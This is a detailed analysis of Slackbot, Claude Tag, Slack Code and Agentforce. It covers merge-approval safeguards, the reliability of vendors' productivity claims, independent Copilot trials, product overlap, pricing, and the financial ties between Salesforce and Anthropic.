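Slack responds to the concern about casual approval by saying that an expert must approve risky steps. Gianna Dimick, a Slack spokesperson, told Gizmodo that Slack Code "requires human sign-off" for actions such as merging code to production, the version customers use. Slack promises on its product page that nothing ships without the user's approval. Steigman and Bowman were more cautious, writing that high-stakes changes "can route to a person".

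The cautious wording better matches how a merge works. At the launch event, Katie Steigman, a vice president of product at Slack, asked Spec to open a pull request and brought in an engineering lead to check it. She then said she would release the change by merging it on GitHub. Anyone with permission to merge on GitHub could do the same without opening the code channel.

GitHub can enforce approval through branch protection rules, which limit who can merge changes into an important version of the code. Anthropic's *How GitHub prompts work* tells customers to turn on these rules if they don't want Claude to approve or merge pull requests. Anthropic also suggests writing "I do the approving and merging" in the request, but warns that Claude can lose track of this instruction. This advice suggests that Slack does not always stop Claude from merging without a person's approval.

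GitHub similarly lets a repository's administrators require an additional approval before anyone merges a pull request from its own agent, Copilot. This is optional too, so a company that sets up neither kind of rule may be relying on the agent to ask first.

The agent's maker can also build in fixed limits. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, Claude cannot approve a deployment (the release of new code to a running system) that is waiting for permission, and no administrator can change this. This protects a company that holds each release until someone approves it, but not one whose systems release new code automatically after every merge.

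Okoone reports that administrators can stop employees outside engineering from shipping code until an engineer reviews it, but doesn't identify the setting. Slack may not turn on this check by default, so companies can test it by having an agent try to merge a harmless change that nobody has approved.

A branch protection rule largely resolves the objection about the thumbs-up. If only two engineers can merge, enthusiasm in the channel isn't enough to release a change. But the rule doesn't ensure that those engineers review changes carefully, and they may have less time for each one as agents produce more.

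Some companies may eventually stop requiring a person to approve merges. Jeff Wang, an executive at Cognition, told reporters at the launch that a person still approves every merge, but that within a year changes might "go through automatically". A customer could remove the requirement in its GitHub settings, and people in the code channel might not notice until the agent merged something without approval.

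## What the reported gains show

Most of the evidence that these agents help people work comes from the companies that sell them, and much of it concerns their own staff. The figures measure four things. Adoption is how many people use an agent and how often. Output is how much the agent produces, such as the number of merged pull requests. Time saved is how much longer a job would have taken without the agent, and someone usually has to guess this. Quality is whether the result was correct, complete and useful.

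An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. An employee who asks for a customer summary every morning raises both adoption and output. But if checking the summary takes 20 minutes and writing it by hand would have taken 15, the employee loses five minutes a day.

The largest numbers measure activity and adoption. Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its third fiscal quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That total covers far more than Slackbot, and it presumably includes tasks whose results nobody used. For Anthropic, Nolan cited Ramp's index of spending by more than 50,000 American companies, in which 34.4% of firms paid for Anthropic's services in May and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. Claude Tag was not yet on sale then, so these figures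 don't measure how many firms use it.

### Anthropic's 65%

The best-known figure for any of these products is 65%. At the June launch, Anthropic wrote that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. On the same day, Nolan reported in Fortune, citing Cat Wu, that Claude Tag was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes the team submits.

Writing code and approving it are different jobs, so an agent could write most of a team's code while engineers approve every change, or it could approve changes that engineers wrote.

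A month later, Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, quoted Wu directly as saying that the internal version "lands 65% of our product PRs". Landing a pull request (PR) means getting it merged. When Willison asked whether this meant all of Anthropic, Wu said it covered only the product engineering team. The most likely explanation is that Claude Tag opens 65% of the pull requests that the team merges. Anthropic's announcement probably described pull requests as code, and Fortune described landing as approving.

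Claude Tag's share of pull requests can be very different from its share of code. Wu told Willison that Claude Code is still the best place for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag suits work such as the steady flow of bug reports. In a hypothetical team that merges 100 pull requests, Claude Tag might open 65 that change 10 lines each, while the other 35 change 200 lines each. Claude Tag would then account for 65% of the pull requests but less than 9% of the changed lines. The two shares may be much closer at Anthropic, but the company hasn't said how large its pull requests are.

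The figure also doesn't show that the team produces more. Wu said engineers no longer have to start Claude Code by hand for each bug report, so some of Claude Tag's 65% replaced work that Claude Code was already doing.

No version of the claim measures quality either. A merged change can contain a bug, and an engineer may reverse it the next day. How strongly a merge indicates quality depends on who reviewed the code beforehand. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that an automated reviewer examines every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. A named engineer must also approve changes to critical parts of the product, but Claude's review can be the only one in what Wu called the "outer layers".

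Wu said the team had taken more than six months to reach this point, dropping human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues. That percentage can only cover issues somebody knew about. A more useful figure would be how often engineers had to reverse or repair Claude's merged changes, compared with changes that people wrote. Anthropic probably has the records to calculate it, because the team adds any change that causes an incident to the reviewer's tests.

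### What Anthropic's staff did with Claude Tag

Anthropic gave more detail in August in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026), which describes several jobs and how long they took. Todorova notes that the times are individual experiences and that results vary. Anthropic chose which examples to publish and included no comparison group, but the examples are detailed enough to examine.

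Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing, needed a document explaining a new feature to customers. Claude wrote a two-page draft in about two minutes. Thanki then had Claude check its claims, gave it two official sources and pasted in part of the discussion that it had missed. After 45 minutes and four versions, the document went to the feature's product lead for review. The 45-minute figure is a better measure of how long the work took than the two-minute one because it includes Thanki's corrections, but it leaves out the product lead's review time.

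Steph Soderborg, who works in product strategy and operations, wanted to know which salespeople had asked for an upcoming feature on a customer's behalf. Claude ran about 20 variations of the search and in 26 minutes returned a list covering about 24 accounts, with a link to each request. The links make it easy to check that an account belongs on the list, but they do not help find accounts that Claude left out. Claude could not open the company's product-feedback hub directly and relied on Slack messages that referred to it, so it could have missed a request that appeared only in the hub.

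Soderborg's next task for Claude shows how much a first search can miss. Claude had to read the channels about incidents, escalations, support and product feedback, and list every problem enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. About 50 minutes later it posted 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones, condensed from about 120 raw findings. When Soderborg asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

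If all 15 were real and separate issues, the first list contained 37 of at least 52, or at most about 71%. The job would have looked just as fast without the check, so speed and completeness need to be measured separately. A manager who used the first list to decide what to repair next might have overlooked a serious fault, and nothing on the list would have shown that it was incomplete.

The second check doesn't prove that 52 is the full number. To estimate the full number, a person could read a few of the channels without looking at Claude's list. If the person found 20 issues and Claude had listed 18 of them, Claude would have caught 90% of the issues the person found.

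Soderborg estimated that the work would have taken at least a week by hand, or would never have happened. Claude saved most of a week if Soderborg would otherwise have done it by hand, but if nobody would have done it, Claude saved no time and instead gave the company a report it may have found valuable.

In the last example, Molly Villagra, a lawyer at Anthropic, set up a channel where Claude does the first legal review of all marketing material. It flags problems such as unsupported claims, works with the marketers to fix them and calls in a lawyer for issues that still need one. The turnaround for each item fell from a day or longer to 30 minutes.

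This helps a marketer with a deadline, but much of that day was probably time in a queue, so the figure doesn't measure how many hours the lawyers saved. It also doesn't measure how often Claude fails to flag a misleading claim, the mistake that matters most in legal review. Villagra has Claude study the lawyers' feedback every Friday and propose better instructions, but lawyers can give feedback only on errors they notice. They could find others by reviewing a random sample of the items Claude passed.

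### Salesforce's hours

Salesforce tested Slackbot on its own employees before the January release. Salesforce's *Meet Slackbot, Your Personal Agent for Work* reports that two-thirds of them had tried it, 80% of those kept using it, and users saved between two and 20 hours a week. It also reports 96% satisfaction, the highest for any AI feature Slack had released. TechRepublic reported that more than 53,000 of 80,000 employees had tried it and noted that the time savings were self-reported. Salesforce doesn't state how many people answered, what it asked them or how they worked out the hours.

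Slack's *How Salesforce Built the AI Agent 85,000+ Employees Can’t Live Without* makes bolder claims. It changes the 80% who kept using Slackbot to 80% who use it "every single day", and applies the saving of up to 20 hours to more than 85,000 employees. On another page, Salesforce limits the 20 hours to Slackbot's "most dedicated users", and ITPro reported at the launch that only some workers had saved that much. The narrower claim is far more believable. One salesperson told Slack that preparing for a meeting with a chief financial officer now took two minutes instead of 60. Even at that rate, a person would need about 21 such meetings a week to save 20 hours.

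In a customer story about its own staff, Salesforce also credits Slackbot with about $6 million in productivity gains, which is surprisingly low given the time savings it reports. It gives no period or method for the figure. If 80% of the 53,000 people who tried Slackbot kept using it, it had about 42,400 regular users. If each saved two hours a week, the bottom of Salesforce's range, together they would save nearly 85,000 hours a week. At $70 an hour, that is about $6 million in a single week. Either the $6 million covers a very short period or only some of the benefits, or the reported hours are too high.

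The satisfaction score has a different weakness, because users who blame themselves for a poor answer may still give the product a good rating. Kate Crotty, who researches user experience at Salesforce, found that people who got an imperfect answer from Slackbot often assumed they had asked the wrong question.

Customers also report large time savings. TechRepublic reported that employees of Beast Industries, which tested Slackbot early, saved at least 90 minutes a day. UC Today's *Benioff Says Slack Was Always Built for the Agentic Era* gives the same figure for Anthropic, Wayfair and reMarkable. Four different companies are unlikely to have measured the same saving, so this looks like a rounded estimate. Anthropic is also not an independent source, because it supplies Slackbot's model.

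### Cognition's tenfold rise

Jeff Wang of Cognition said at a press briefing that the company's merged pull requests had increased tenfold over "the last few months", while its number of employees grew by about 40% (Nuñez). That works out to roughly seven times as many merged pull requests per employee. Wang gave no starting number, exact dates or method.

The kind of work may also have changed. Wang said Cognition's sales team now reports many of the bugs, and Rob Seaman said companies used to leave many such problems unrecorded because nobody knew how quickly an engineer could fix them. Fixing them helps customers, but if small repairs make up much of the rise, Cognition's useful output has probably grown much less than tenfold.

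### Trials of a similar assistant

No researcher or government appears to have published an independent trial of Claude Tag, Slackbot or Slack Code. The closest evidence is about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Like Slackbot, it is a personal agent that works with its user's permissions.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) is the strongest study because it gave the assistant to randomly chosen workers. In other trials, the people with access were often volunteers, who may already have been keener on AI or better at using it.

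The UK government has published several evaluations. The largest, the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave licences to staff in 12 organizations. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed both users and non-users. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) relied mainly on diaries in which people recorded each task.

| Trial | Design | Size | Main result |
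| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Six-month experiment with random assignment | 7,137 workers at 66 firms | Users spent two fewer hours a week on email; no detected change in the quantity or mix of tasks |
| UK government | Users' own estimates, no comparison group | 20,000 licences | 26 minutes saved a day |
| DWP | Survey of users and non-users, no random assignment | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
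| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, interviews and some observed tasks | 1,000 licences; 32% of participants returned a diary | Small savings on most tasks; no evidence of higher productivity |

The time savings are fairly consistent. Two hours a week is 24 minutes a working day, which lies between the two British estimates and matches the bottom of Salesforce's range for Slackbot. But the 90 minutes a day that Slackbot's customers report is three to five times the British estimates.

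Slackbot may well save more time than Copilot did. The British trials ended by March 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Copilot's users mostly used it to summarize, draft and search, whereas Claude Tag can finish a job and deliver a file or pull request. The trials are therefore better evidence about how to measure such products than about how well today's agents work.

The trade department used a stricter definition of time saved than the companies do. If someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. Under this rule, Soderborg's list of customer problems might have counted as a few extra minutes of work rather than a week saved. That seems harsh if the list was useful, but it stops a company from claiming to have saved hours that nobody would have spent.

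The same trial shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of productivity. Seventy-two percent of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, and many noticed time savings in their own jobs. Yet the evaluators found no evidence that these savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. Only six of those colleagues took part in the interviews, so this is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. Even so, the trial shows that the 96% satisfaction with Slackbot can't establish whether Salesforce gets more done.

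The trials provide the least evidence about quality. At DWP, users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users did. These were self-ratings, and many users said Copilot's text still needed editing. In the trade department, scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot, partly because of poor results, and participants reported that it sometimes made things up. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that accuracy varied considerably by task.

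Researchers in the randomized experiment gave the assistant to individuals, so they did not test a claim central to Claude Tag and Slack Code. Anthropic and Slack argue that the gains are larger when a whole team works with the same agent. A test of this would have to assign teams or channels at random, because everyone in a channel shares Claude Tag. For example, a company with 40 similar support channels could turn it on in 20 chosen at random for three months, then compare customer waiting times, staff hours and the number of reopened cases.

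## Whether the products do the same job

Economists call two products substitutes if people who get more of one want less of the other, like butter and margarine. Products are complements if having one makes the other more useful, like printers and ink. The same two products can be substitutes for one task and complements for another. A team might stop asking Slackbot for channel summaries once it has Claude Tag, yet use Slackbot more for customer research because Claude Tag's investigations leave more information in Slack for Slackbot to find.

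When Claude Tag launched, many people saw it as a substitute for Slackbot. Engadget headlined its launch report *Sorry, Slackbot. Claude Is Taking Your Job* (Moon, 2026). Others said it would replace Agentforce too. Claude Tag displaces these products only if it has the same buyers and does the same tasks, and if customers who adopt it use the others less as a result.

### The confusion inside Salesforce

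The Information reported in June that some Salesforce employees were confused to see their company promote Claude Tag on social media when Slack already sold a similar product. Some thought the difference was "miniscule", according to Semjonova (2026), in *Claude Tag Raises a Bigger Question*, an article for the trade publication Salesforce Ben. Andrej Karpathy, who works at Anthropic, added to the uncertainty by contrasting Claude Tag with "some crappy Slack bot" in a since-deleted post.

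Gaurav Kheterpal, a member of a Salesforce advisory board, wrote of being both excited and confused by the announcement. Keenan (2026) reports in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Kheterpal also called Claude Tag "what Slackbot was supposed to be". These reactions are good evidence that Salesforce had not explained the difference, but weaker evidence about customers, because the product was only days old and nobody reported how many employees shared the view.

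Slack's leaders reportedly replied that Claude Tag can access only the channels people add it to, while Slackbot can access the whole workspace. Keenan writes that many employees found this distinction trivial. Neither claim matches how the companies now describe the products, although the distinction would matter a good deal if it were accurate.

Claude Tag can also search public channels it has not joined, as Anthropic explains. When Steph Soderborg of Anthropic looked for customers who had requested a feature, Claude searched several channels and "the wider workspace", according to Todorova. An administrator can limit the search to channels Claude has joined, which would make the first half of the leaders' statement true. The leaders may have relied on the launch post, in which Anthropic told customers to grant Claude access to "selected channels".

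Slackbot searches only what the person asking can open, including all the private channels they belong to. When someone asks Claude Tag a question in one channel, it cannot search private channels elsewhere. If the answer is in a public channel, both agents may well find it.

### Who buys them

Claude Tag works only in Slack, so all its customers are Slack customers too. In June The Next Web reported that Anthropic planned to extend it to Microsoft Teams and email within weeks, but Anthropic's current guide still lists only Slack. In most companies, the same IT department probably decides on both agents.

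A company seldom has to choose between Claude Tag and Slackbot. Slackbot comes with two of Slack's paid plans, and Anthropic charges for Claude Tag's work in channels by use, with no extra charge per person. A company that prefers Claude Tag would save money on Slackbot only by moving to a cheaper Slack plan and losing its current plan's other features. Claude Tag could therefore take over much of Slackbot's work long before Salesforce lost any subscription revenue.

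Agentforce has different buyers, who usually want agents that use their Salesforce records. Many also want those agents to serve the public through a website or WhatsApp. A shopper asking about a refund on a website can't tag Claude in the retailer's Slack. The claim about shared buyers is strong for Slackbot, but for Agentforce it applies only to agents that companies build for their own employees.

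### How the tasks came to overlap

"It is your agent. It is not for your teams," Ryan Gavin, Slack's marketing chief, said of Slackbot in The AI Economy's *Meet Slackbot, Your New Worksidekick*. Slack has since moved away from that position. In July, Slack (2026) enabled Slackbot to run Python code in a sandbox and build "surfaces", which are live reports and dashboards that a team can pin in a channel and comment on. Salesforce now advertises it as *Slackbot, the AI teammate for everyone* and invites teams to tag it into channels, although some customers may not have that feature yet.

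Anthropic's agent has moved in the other direction, toward personal use. Besides working in channels, Claude Tag answers direct messages and, according to Anthropic, opens in a panel at the side of the Slack window. Soderborg and a colleague in marketing, Hema Thanki, each have a private channel where they use Claude much like a personal assistant. Anthropic suggests that customers also use a private channel for scratch questions and digests of channels they don't follow.

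Both products can now search Slack, summarize a discussion, clean up a spreadsheet, draft a document or produce a report every Monday. For these tasks, they can fairly be called substitutes. Their differences are clearer in a longer job that involves both a customer's account and the company's code.

### A fault and a renewal

Suppose a company sells billing software to a chain of clinics. The clinics report that their monthly export is missing rows, and their contract is up for renewal in six weeks. The account's salesperson has a call with them tomorrow.

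The salesperson first needs a private briefing. Slackbot suits this best because it can combine the customer's Salesforce history with messages from the private channel where the sales manager has said how large a discount the company would accept. The briefing should include that figure, but the support team should not see it. Slack gives a similar example, in which Slackbot uses Slack channels, past Salesforce opportunities and the web to prepare an account executive for a competitive deal.

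Claude Tag competes with Slackbot here, since it could write a briefing in a direct message using whatever tools the salesperson has connected. Salesforce in Claude, the plugin the two companies released in August, has 37 ready-made sales skills, including preparing for meetings and reviewing the health of a deal. For a salesperson who already works in Anthropic's application all day, the plugin may be a closer substitute for Slackbot than Claude Tag is.

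Next, the salesperson posts the complaint in the support channel and tags Claude. Claude compares the missing rows with recent software releases. A support worker adds that a second customer has the same problem, and an engineer rules out one suspected cause. Claude Tag is the best choice for this step because everyone can direct the same investigation and Claude already has access to the monitoring system and the code in that channel. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* calls Claude Tag "our first responder for internal bugs".

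If the team could tag Slackbot, Slackbot could at least collect earlier complaints. But it would use the salesperson's permissions, which probably don't extend to the monitoring system, so an engineer with the right access would have to ask it instead.

After the call, the salesperson wants to mark the renewal as at risk and offer 20% off. The company requires a manager to approve any discount above 10%. Slackbot can prepare the change for the salesperson to confirm, and Salesforce can apply the rule before the discount takes effect. Since August, the approval request can also appear in Slack, and Slack says the manager can see the details and decide there. A company with hundreds of similar renewals might prefer an Agentforce agent that follows the same procedure every time.

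Claude Tag could make this change too if an administrator had connected Salesforce to the channel. The discount rule would presumably still apply, since it is set in Salesforce, not in the agent. But the customer record would normally show that the change was made by Claude's account rather than the salesperson's.

Finally, someone has to repair the export. Claude Tag has an advantage because it has already read the evidence and can go on to open a draft pull request. Devin or GitHub Copilot could also do the repair in a code channel. Slackbot can now run code, but Slack offers this for analysing data and files. For specialized work, Slackbot can bring in another agent, such as Cursor's.

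| Step | Best suited | Could also do it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Brief the salesperson privately | Slackbot | Claude Tag in a direct message; Salesforce in Claude |
| Investigate with the team | Claude Tag | Slackbot, if the team can tag it and the person asking has access |
| Update the record under business rules | Slackbot, or an Agentforce agent for a fixed procedure | Claude Tag, if an administrator connects Salesforce |
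| Repair the code | Claude Tag in a code channel | Devin or GitHub Copilot |

At least two products could do each step, so a company that wanted only one agent could handle much of the work with Claude Tag. The company would have to set up more connections, and the salesperson could no longer use private sales channels as easily. With Slackbot alone, the company would still need a coding agent for the last step.

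### Salesforce's description of layers

Semjonova asked Salesforce's public help agent how the products fit together. It answered that Agentforce, Slackbot and Claude Tag "work together as integrated layers". According to the agent, Agentforce coordinates agents and workflows, Slackbot is where people talk to Salesforce, and Claude Tag brings Claude into a conversation to summarize it or analyse documents. A user would start with Slackbot and tag Claude when a job needed "advanced AI".

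Semjonova objects that Slackbot also uses AI, so the description doesn't explain how Claude Tag is more advanced. This is a good objection, particularly since both products run on Claude. An employee with a question about a contract could not tell from this advice which product to ask.

The answer also came from an AI agent, so it may not be a considered statement of Salesforce's policy. The part about Agentforce coordinating all the interactions is doubtful, because Claude Tag reaches a company's systems through Anthropic's own proxy and Anthropic doesn't require customers to have Agentforce.

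Salesforce offered a more useful division in August, with Slackbot for personal productivity, Claude Tag for team decisions and Slack Code for coding with a team. The renewal example broadly fits this division. But Salesforce also sells Slackbot as a teammate for whole channels, which is the job it assigned to Claude Tag.

### Where Agentforce Coworker fits

Salesforce introduced another assistant, Agentforce Coworker, in May, a few weeks before Claude Tag. It answers questions and carries out tasks from the search bar in Salesforce. *Salesforce Introduces Agenforce Coworker to “Replace” Salesforce Search* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called it the "biggest thing" the company had introduced that quarter and suggested that it replaces the old Salesforce search.

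In one sample question from Salesforce's *Meet Agentforce Coworker*, a user asks which accounts have open P1 (top-priority) cases and renewals due in the next 90 days. If support had classed the missing rows as a P1 case, asking this would have turned up the clinics before the salesperson thought to look. Coworker can then escalate the case to engineers, alert the account's owner in Slack and draft an update for the customer. It hands parts of the work to specialized agents, such as a Tableau agent that builds charts, and it follows the user's permissions and the company's business rules.

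On one page, Salesforce describes Coworker as a single assistant that works across Salesforce, Slack, Microsoft Teams, ChatGPT and Claude. Salesforce first says there that Coworker is generally available, but further down says that it is in beta and that the versions for Teams, ChatGPT and Claude are due later in the year. Customers should therefore check which versions they can use.

Semjonova says customers might choose between Coworker and Claude Tag. Slackbot seems a closer rival to Coworker than Claude Tag is. Slackbot and Coworker each work for one person with that person's permissions, search Slack and Salesforce, and can call on Agentforce agents. Slackbot now opens inside Salesforce too, where it can appear alongside Coworker, and both run on Claude by default.

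Salesforce has therefore created some of the overlap itself. If a sales team uses Slackbot less next year, it might be because its members have started typing their questions into the Salesforce search bar rather than because of Claude Tag.

### Whether one reduces use of the others

This part of the displacement claim has the least evidence. Neither company has published figures on how customers' use of Slackbot or Agentforce changed after they adopted Claude Tag. The Next Web reported that Salesforce had closed 29,000 Agentforce deals, but that was before Claude Tag went on sale. Salesforce has reported growing Slackbot use among its own staff, but hasn't said whether those employees also had Claude Tag.

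Claude Tag could displace some use of Slackbot even if Slackbot's use grew overall. Suppose a company's employees sent Slackbot 1,000 requests a week in June and 1,500 in November. If they would have sent 1,800 without Claude Tag, it displaced 300 requests a week. A company could measure this by giving Claude Tag to randomly chosen teams and comparing their Slackbot use with that of the other teams.

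Habit is the best reason to expect some displacement, because a team that already has Claude in its channel can ask it a quick question without opening another assistant. UC Today's *Claude Tag Lands in Slack, and Project Teams Get an AI* describes many competing agents whose makers promise much the same thing in the same window, and expects the one that becomes the channel's default to benefit.

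Slack doesn't limit ordinary Slackbot messages on its Enterprise+ plan, though it may later limit the features that need more computing power, with 30 days' notice, whereas every job Claude Tag does in a channel draws on a balance the company has to fund. Companies therefore have a financial reason to want employees to take simple questions to Slackbot and save Claude Tag for work that needs it.

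Salesforce uses several of the products together. Its employees use Slackbot as the entry point to more than 20 specialized agents, and those who use Slackbot more also send more work to the other agents, so Slackbot and Agentforce are complements there. Salesforce's product page lists Claude among the agents Slackbot can bring in, but it's unclear from the page whether this means Claude Tag.

Anthropic's staff have more than one assistant too. Todorova reports that when Soderborg had Claude search for customer requests, another internal assistant had already posted a first list. Claude merged that list with its own and removed the duplicates. Todorova doesn't name the other assistant, so it may not have been Slackbot. Still, two agents did the same task and the employee used both results, so products that look like substitutes can work as complements.

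Salesforce and Anthropic have commercial reasons to use each other's products, so accounts from outside customers would be better evidence. Few customers have described using both agents. Webflow's chief revenue officer calls Slackbot "one of the most used AI tools in our stack" but doesn't name the others. Mural's chief revenue officer gets a daily Slackbot brief on the company's top 25 accounts in each segment, while the customers Anthropic quotes use Claude Tag for bugs, code and support questions. This suggests sales staff and engineers may settle on different agents, though Salesforce and Anthropic each chose quotations that suited their own product.

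Slackbot is most likely to lose to Claude Tag the quick questions that people would rather ask in front of their team. Agentforce faces the most competition where a company has built a simple agent for employees, such as one that answers IT questions, because a team could give Claude Tag the same documents and a standing instruction. Agentforce agents that serve the public or follow a fixed refund procedure face much less competition from Claude Tag.

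Even a large shift toward Claude Tag would have some benefit for Salesforce, because people have to use it in Slack, which Salesforce owns. Keenan, a paid adviser to Salesforce, argues that this is why Benioff promotes a rival's product.

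## What Salesforce and Anthropic depend on each other for

Salesforce pays Anthropic to use Claude, lets it sell a product inside Slack, owns a small part of it and competes with it for some of the same work. If a team moves its questions from Slackbot to Claude Tag, Salesforce's own assistant gets less use, but Salesforce keeps the Slack subscription, spends less on running Slackbot and owns shares in Anthropic, which gains the usage. Whether Salesforce gains overall depends on the sums involved, some of which are much smaller than the headlines suggest.

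### Who is paid for each answer

| What someone uses | What the customer pays for | Who receives the payment |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Slackbot | A Slack plan, priced per person | Salesforce, which then pays for Claude |
| Claude Tag in a channel | The tokens Claude uses | Anthropic |
| Claude Tag in a direct message | Usually the user's own Claude account | Anthropic |
| Claude in a code channel | Claude's work; the channel is free on every Slack plan | Anthropic |

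Anthropic receives money from Slackbot indirectly. The customer pays Salesforce, which pays for a model that runs on Amazon's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that cloud companies keep a fee when they sell Claude. Amazon therefore presumably keeps part of this money. Neither Salesforce nor Anthropic has disclosed what a Slackbot request costs.

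Anthropic bills customers directly for Claude Tag. Neither company has announced a commission for Salesforce. Salesforce benefits because those customers have to keep paying for Slack.

TNW took the free code channels as a sign that Salesforce expects the value to be in the agents' work. But companies have also long given away complements to sell their main product. If free code channels keep engineers in Slack, Salesforce can earn its return from Slack subscriptions.

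### A price per person and a price per use

A company that pays per person knows its bill in advance. If one of its employees asks Slackbot ten times as many questions, Salesforce usually earns nothing extra but has to pay for more tokens, so it has a reason to keep each request small or use a cheaper model.

Companies pay per use for Claude Tag in channels, so Anthropic earns more when Claude does more, including routines and work that Claude starts by itself. Anthropic still has a reason to keep Claude from annoying teams, since they can turn off its automatic replies, but customers should check what those replies cost.

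Anthropic says each new channel starts with a default spending limit, in addition to the organization's overall cap. Administrators get alerts when spending reaches 75% and 95% of a limit. Claude declines a job that would exceed the limit rather than stopping halfway through. The person who asked can then request more money without leaving Slack.

The usage figures in the following example are invented. The token prices, $5 per million read and $25 per million written, are those The Next Web gave in May for Opus 4.7, an older Claude model. A customer would need to substitute the current prices for its chosen model.

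Suppose a support channel has 40 members and a limit of $500 a month. An average job costs $2, of which $1.50 is for the 300,000 tokens Claude reads and $0.50 is for the 20,000 it writes.

| Jobs so far this month | Total spending | What happens |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 188 | $376 | Spending has passed 75% of the limit, so administrators get the first alert |
| 238 | $476 | Spending has passed 95%, so they get the second alert |
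| 250 | $500 | The channel has used its whole limit |
| 251 | Would be $502 | Claude declines the job |

If people request ten jobs a day for 21 working days, the channel's spending reaches $420 and triggers only the first alert. If routines and automatic replies add two jobs a day, the total rises to 252 jobs and Claude declines the last two. The second alert then comes 12 jobs before the limit, which gives administrators about one working day to respond.

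The organization's cap can also stop work in a channel that hasn't reached its own limit. If ten channels each have a $500 limit but the organization's cap is $3,000, people in six busy channels can use all the money before anyone in the other four makes a request.

Suppose a personal assistant costs $20 a month per person, another invented price. The same 40 people would pay $800 a month however many requests they made. At $2 per job, 100 requests would cost $200 and 1,000 would cost $2,000. The two methods cost the same at 400 requests a month, or ten per person. A real comparison is harder because the price of a Slack plan also covers the chat application, which Claude Tag's customers need too.

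S&P Global (2026) reports that Salesforce is itself expanding pricing based on consumption and results, but that more than 95% of its revenue is still ratable, meaning spread evenly over each contract.

One reason to do this is that agents may reduce the number of people who need a subscription. Benioff said in August 2025 that agents had allowed Salesforce to cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. A customer that did the same would need up to 4,000 fewer licences. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Benioff told analysts in December that the seats customers buy are "durable". Salesforce's own staff cuts are a reason to doubt that this is true for every department.

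### What the $300 million buys

Benioff expected Salesforce to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026. He said on the All-In podcast that almost all of it would go on coding, so the money would mainly pay for Salesforce's engineers to use Claude, rather than for running Slackbot. Salesforce's total payments for Claude could be higher once its spending on Slackbot and Agentforce is included.

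The $300 million bill is about two-thirds of 1% of either company's revenue, so losing the account wouldn't hurt Anthropic much, and Salesforce could pay twice as much without much trouble. Salesforce (2026) forecast revenue of $46.1 billion to $46.4 billion for the fiscal year that ends in January 2027. By July, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, according to 董's *Anthropic攻入微软腹地* ("Anthropic pushes into Microsoft's heartland"), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

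Benioff nevertheless wants to control the cost. On the same podcast, he called for an "intermediary layer" that would send difficult tasks to Claude and simpler ones to smaller, cheaper models. Moving a third of the spending to models that cost a fifth as much would save $80 million a year, which would be useful to Salesforce but would barely affect Anthropic.

### Revenue from Agentforce and Slack

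Agentforce is growing quickly, but Salesforce has changed how it reports the growth. The company measured Agentforce by annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of customers' current contracts. That figure rose from $800 million at the start of the year to about $1.2 billion in the spring and more than $1.5 billion by the end of July.

The last figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Starting that quarter, Salesforce also counted Slackbot, its other AI products and Headless 360, the system that gives outside agents access to Salesforce's data and business rules. Some of the increase may come from the wider definition.

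In December, Salesforce gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, noted that the company reported only its count of completed tasks, and that the previous quarter's count of 4 billion was "recalibrated". In August, Salesforce had put that count at 3.2 billion, so it must have changed how it counts tasks too. These figures can't show whether Claude Tag is taking business from Agentforce.

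The Next Web reported in May that Slack's revenue would reach $3 billion this year, or about 6.5% of Salesforce's total. In its August results, Salesforce gave no revenue figure for Slack, but said that Slack's net new orders had grown faster than in any quarter since Salesforce bought it, and that the number of Slackbot users had more than doubled in three months. Claude Tag was on sale for just over five weeks of that quarter, so it probably explains little of the growth in orders. It also hadn't stopped people from trying Slackbot.

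### The stake after Anthropic's public offering

Salesforce's investment arm put about $50 million into Anthropic in early 2023 and joined every later funding round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*. Navirum's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an analysis by a Salesforce consultancy, presents the investment as a bet that the companies making AI models would capture much of the value. Benioff, however, has said Salesforce invested in Anthropic because Microsoft had blocked it from investing in OpenAI.

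Reports from June differ on the size of Salesforce's stake in Anthropic. When Claude Tag was released, The Next Web described the stake as roughly 1% of a company worth $380 billion. But a new funding round had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Bloomberg had put Salesforce's shares at about $5 billion, which is close to 0.5% of that valuation.

The claim that the first $50 million had grown about 100-fold is also wrong, because the $5 billion includes shares that Salesforce bought later. Salesforce had invested more than $300 million in total, so its money had grown at most about 17-fold.

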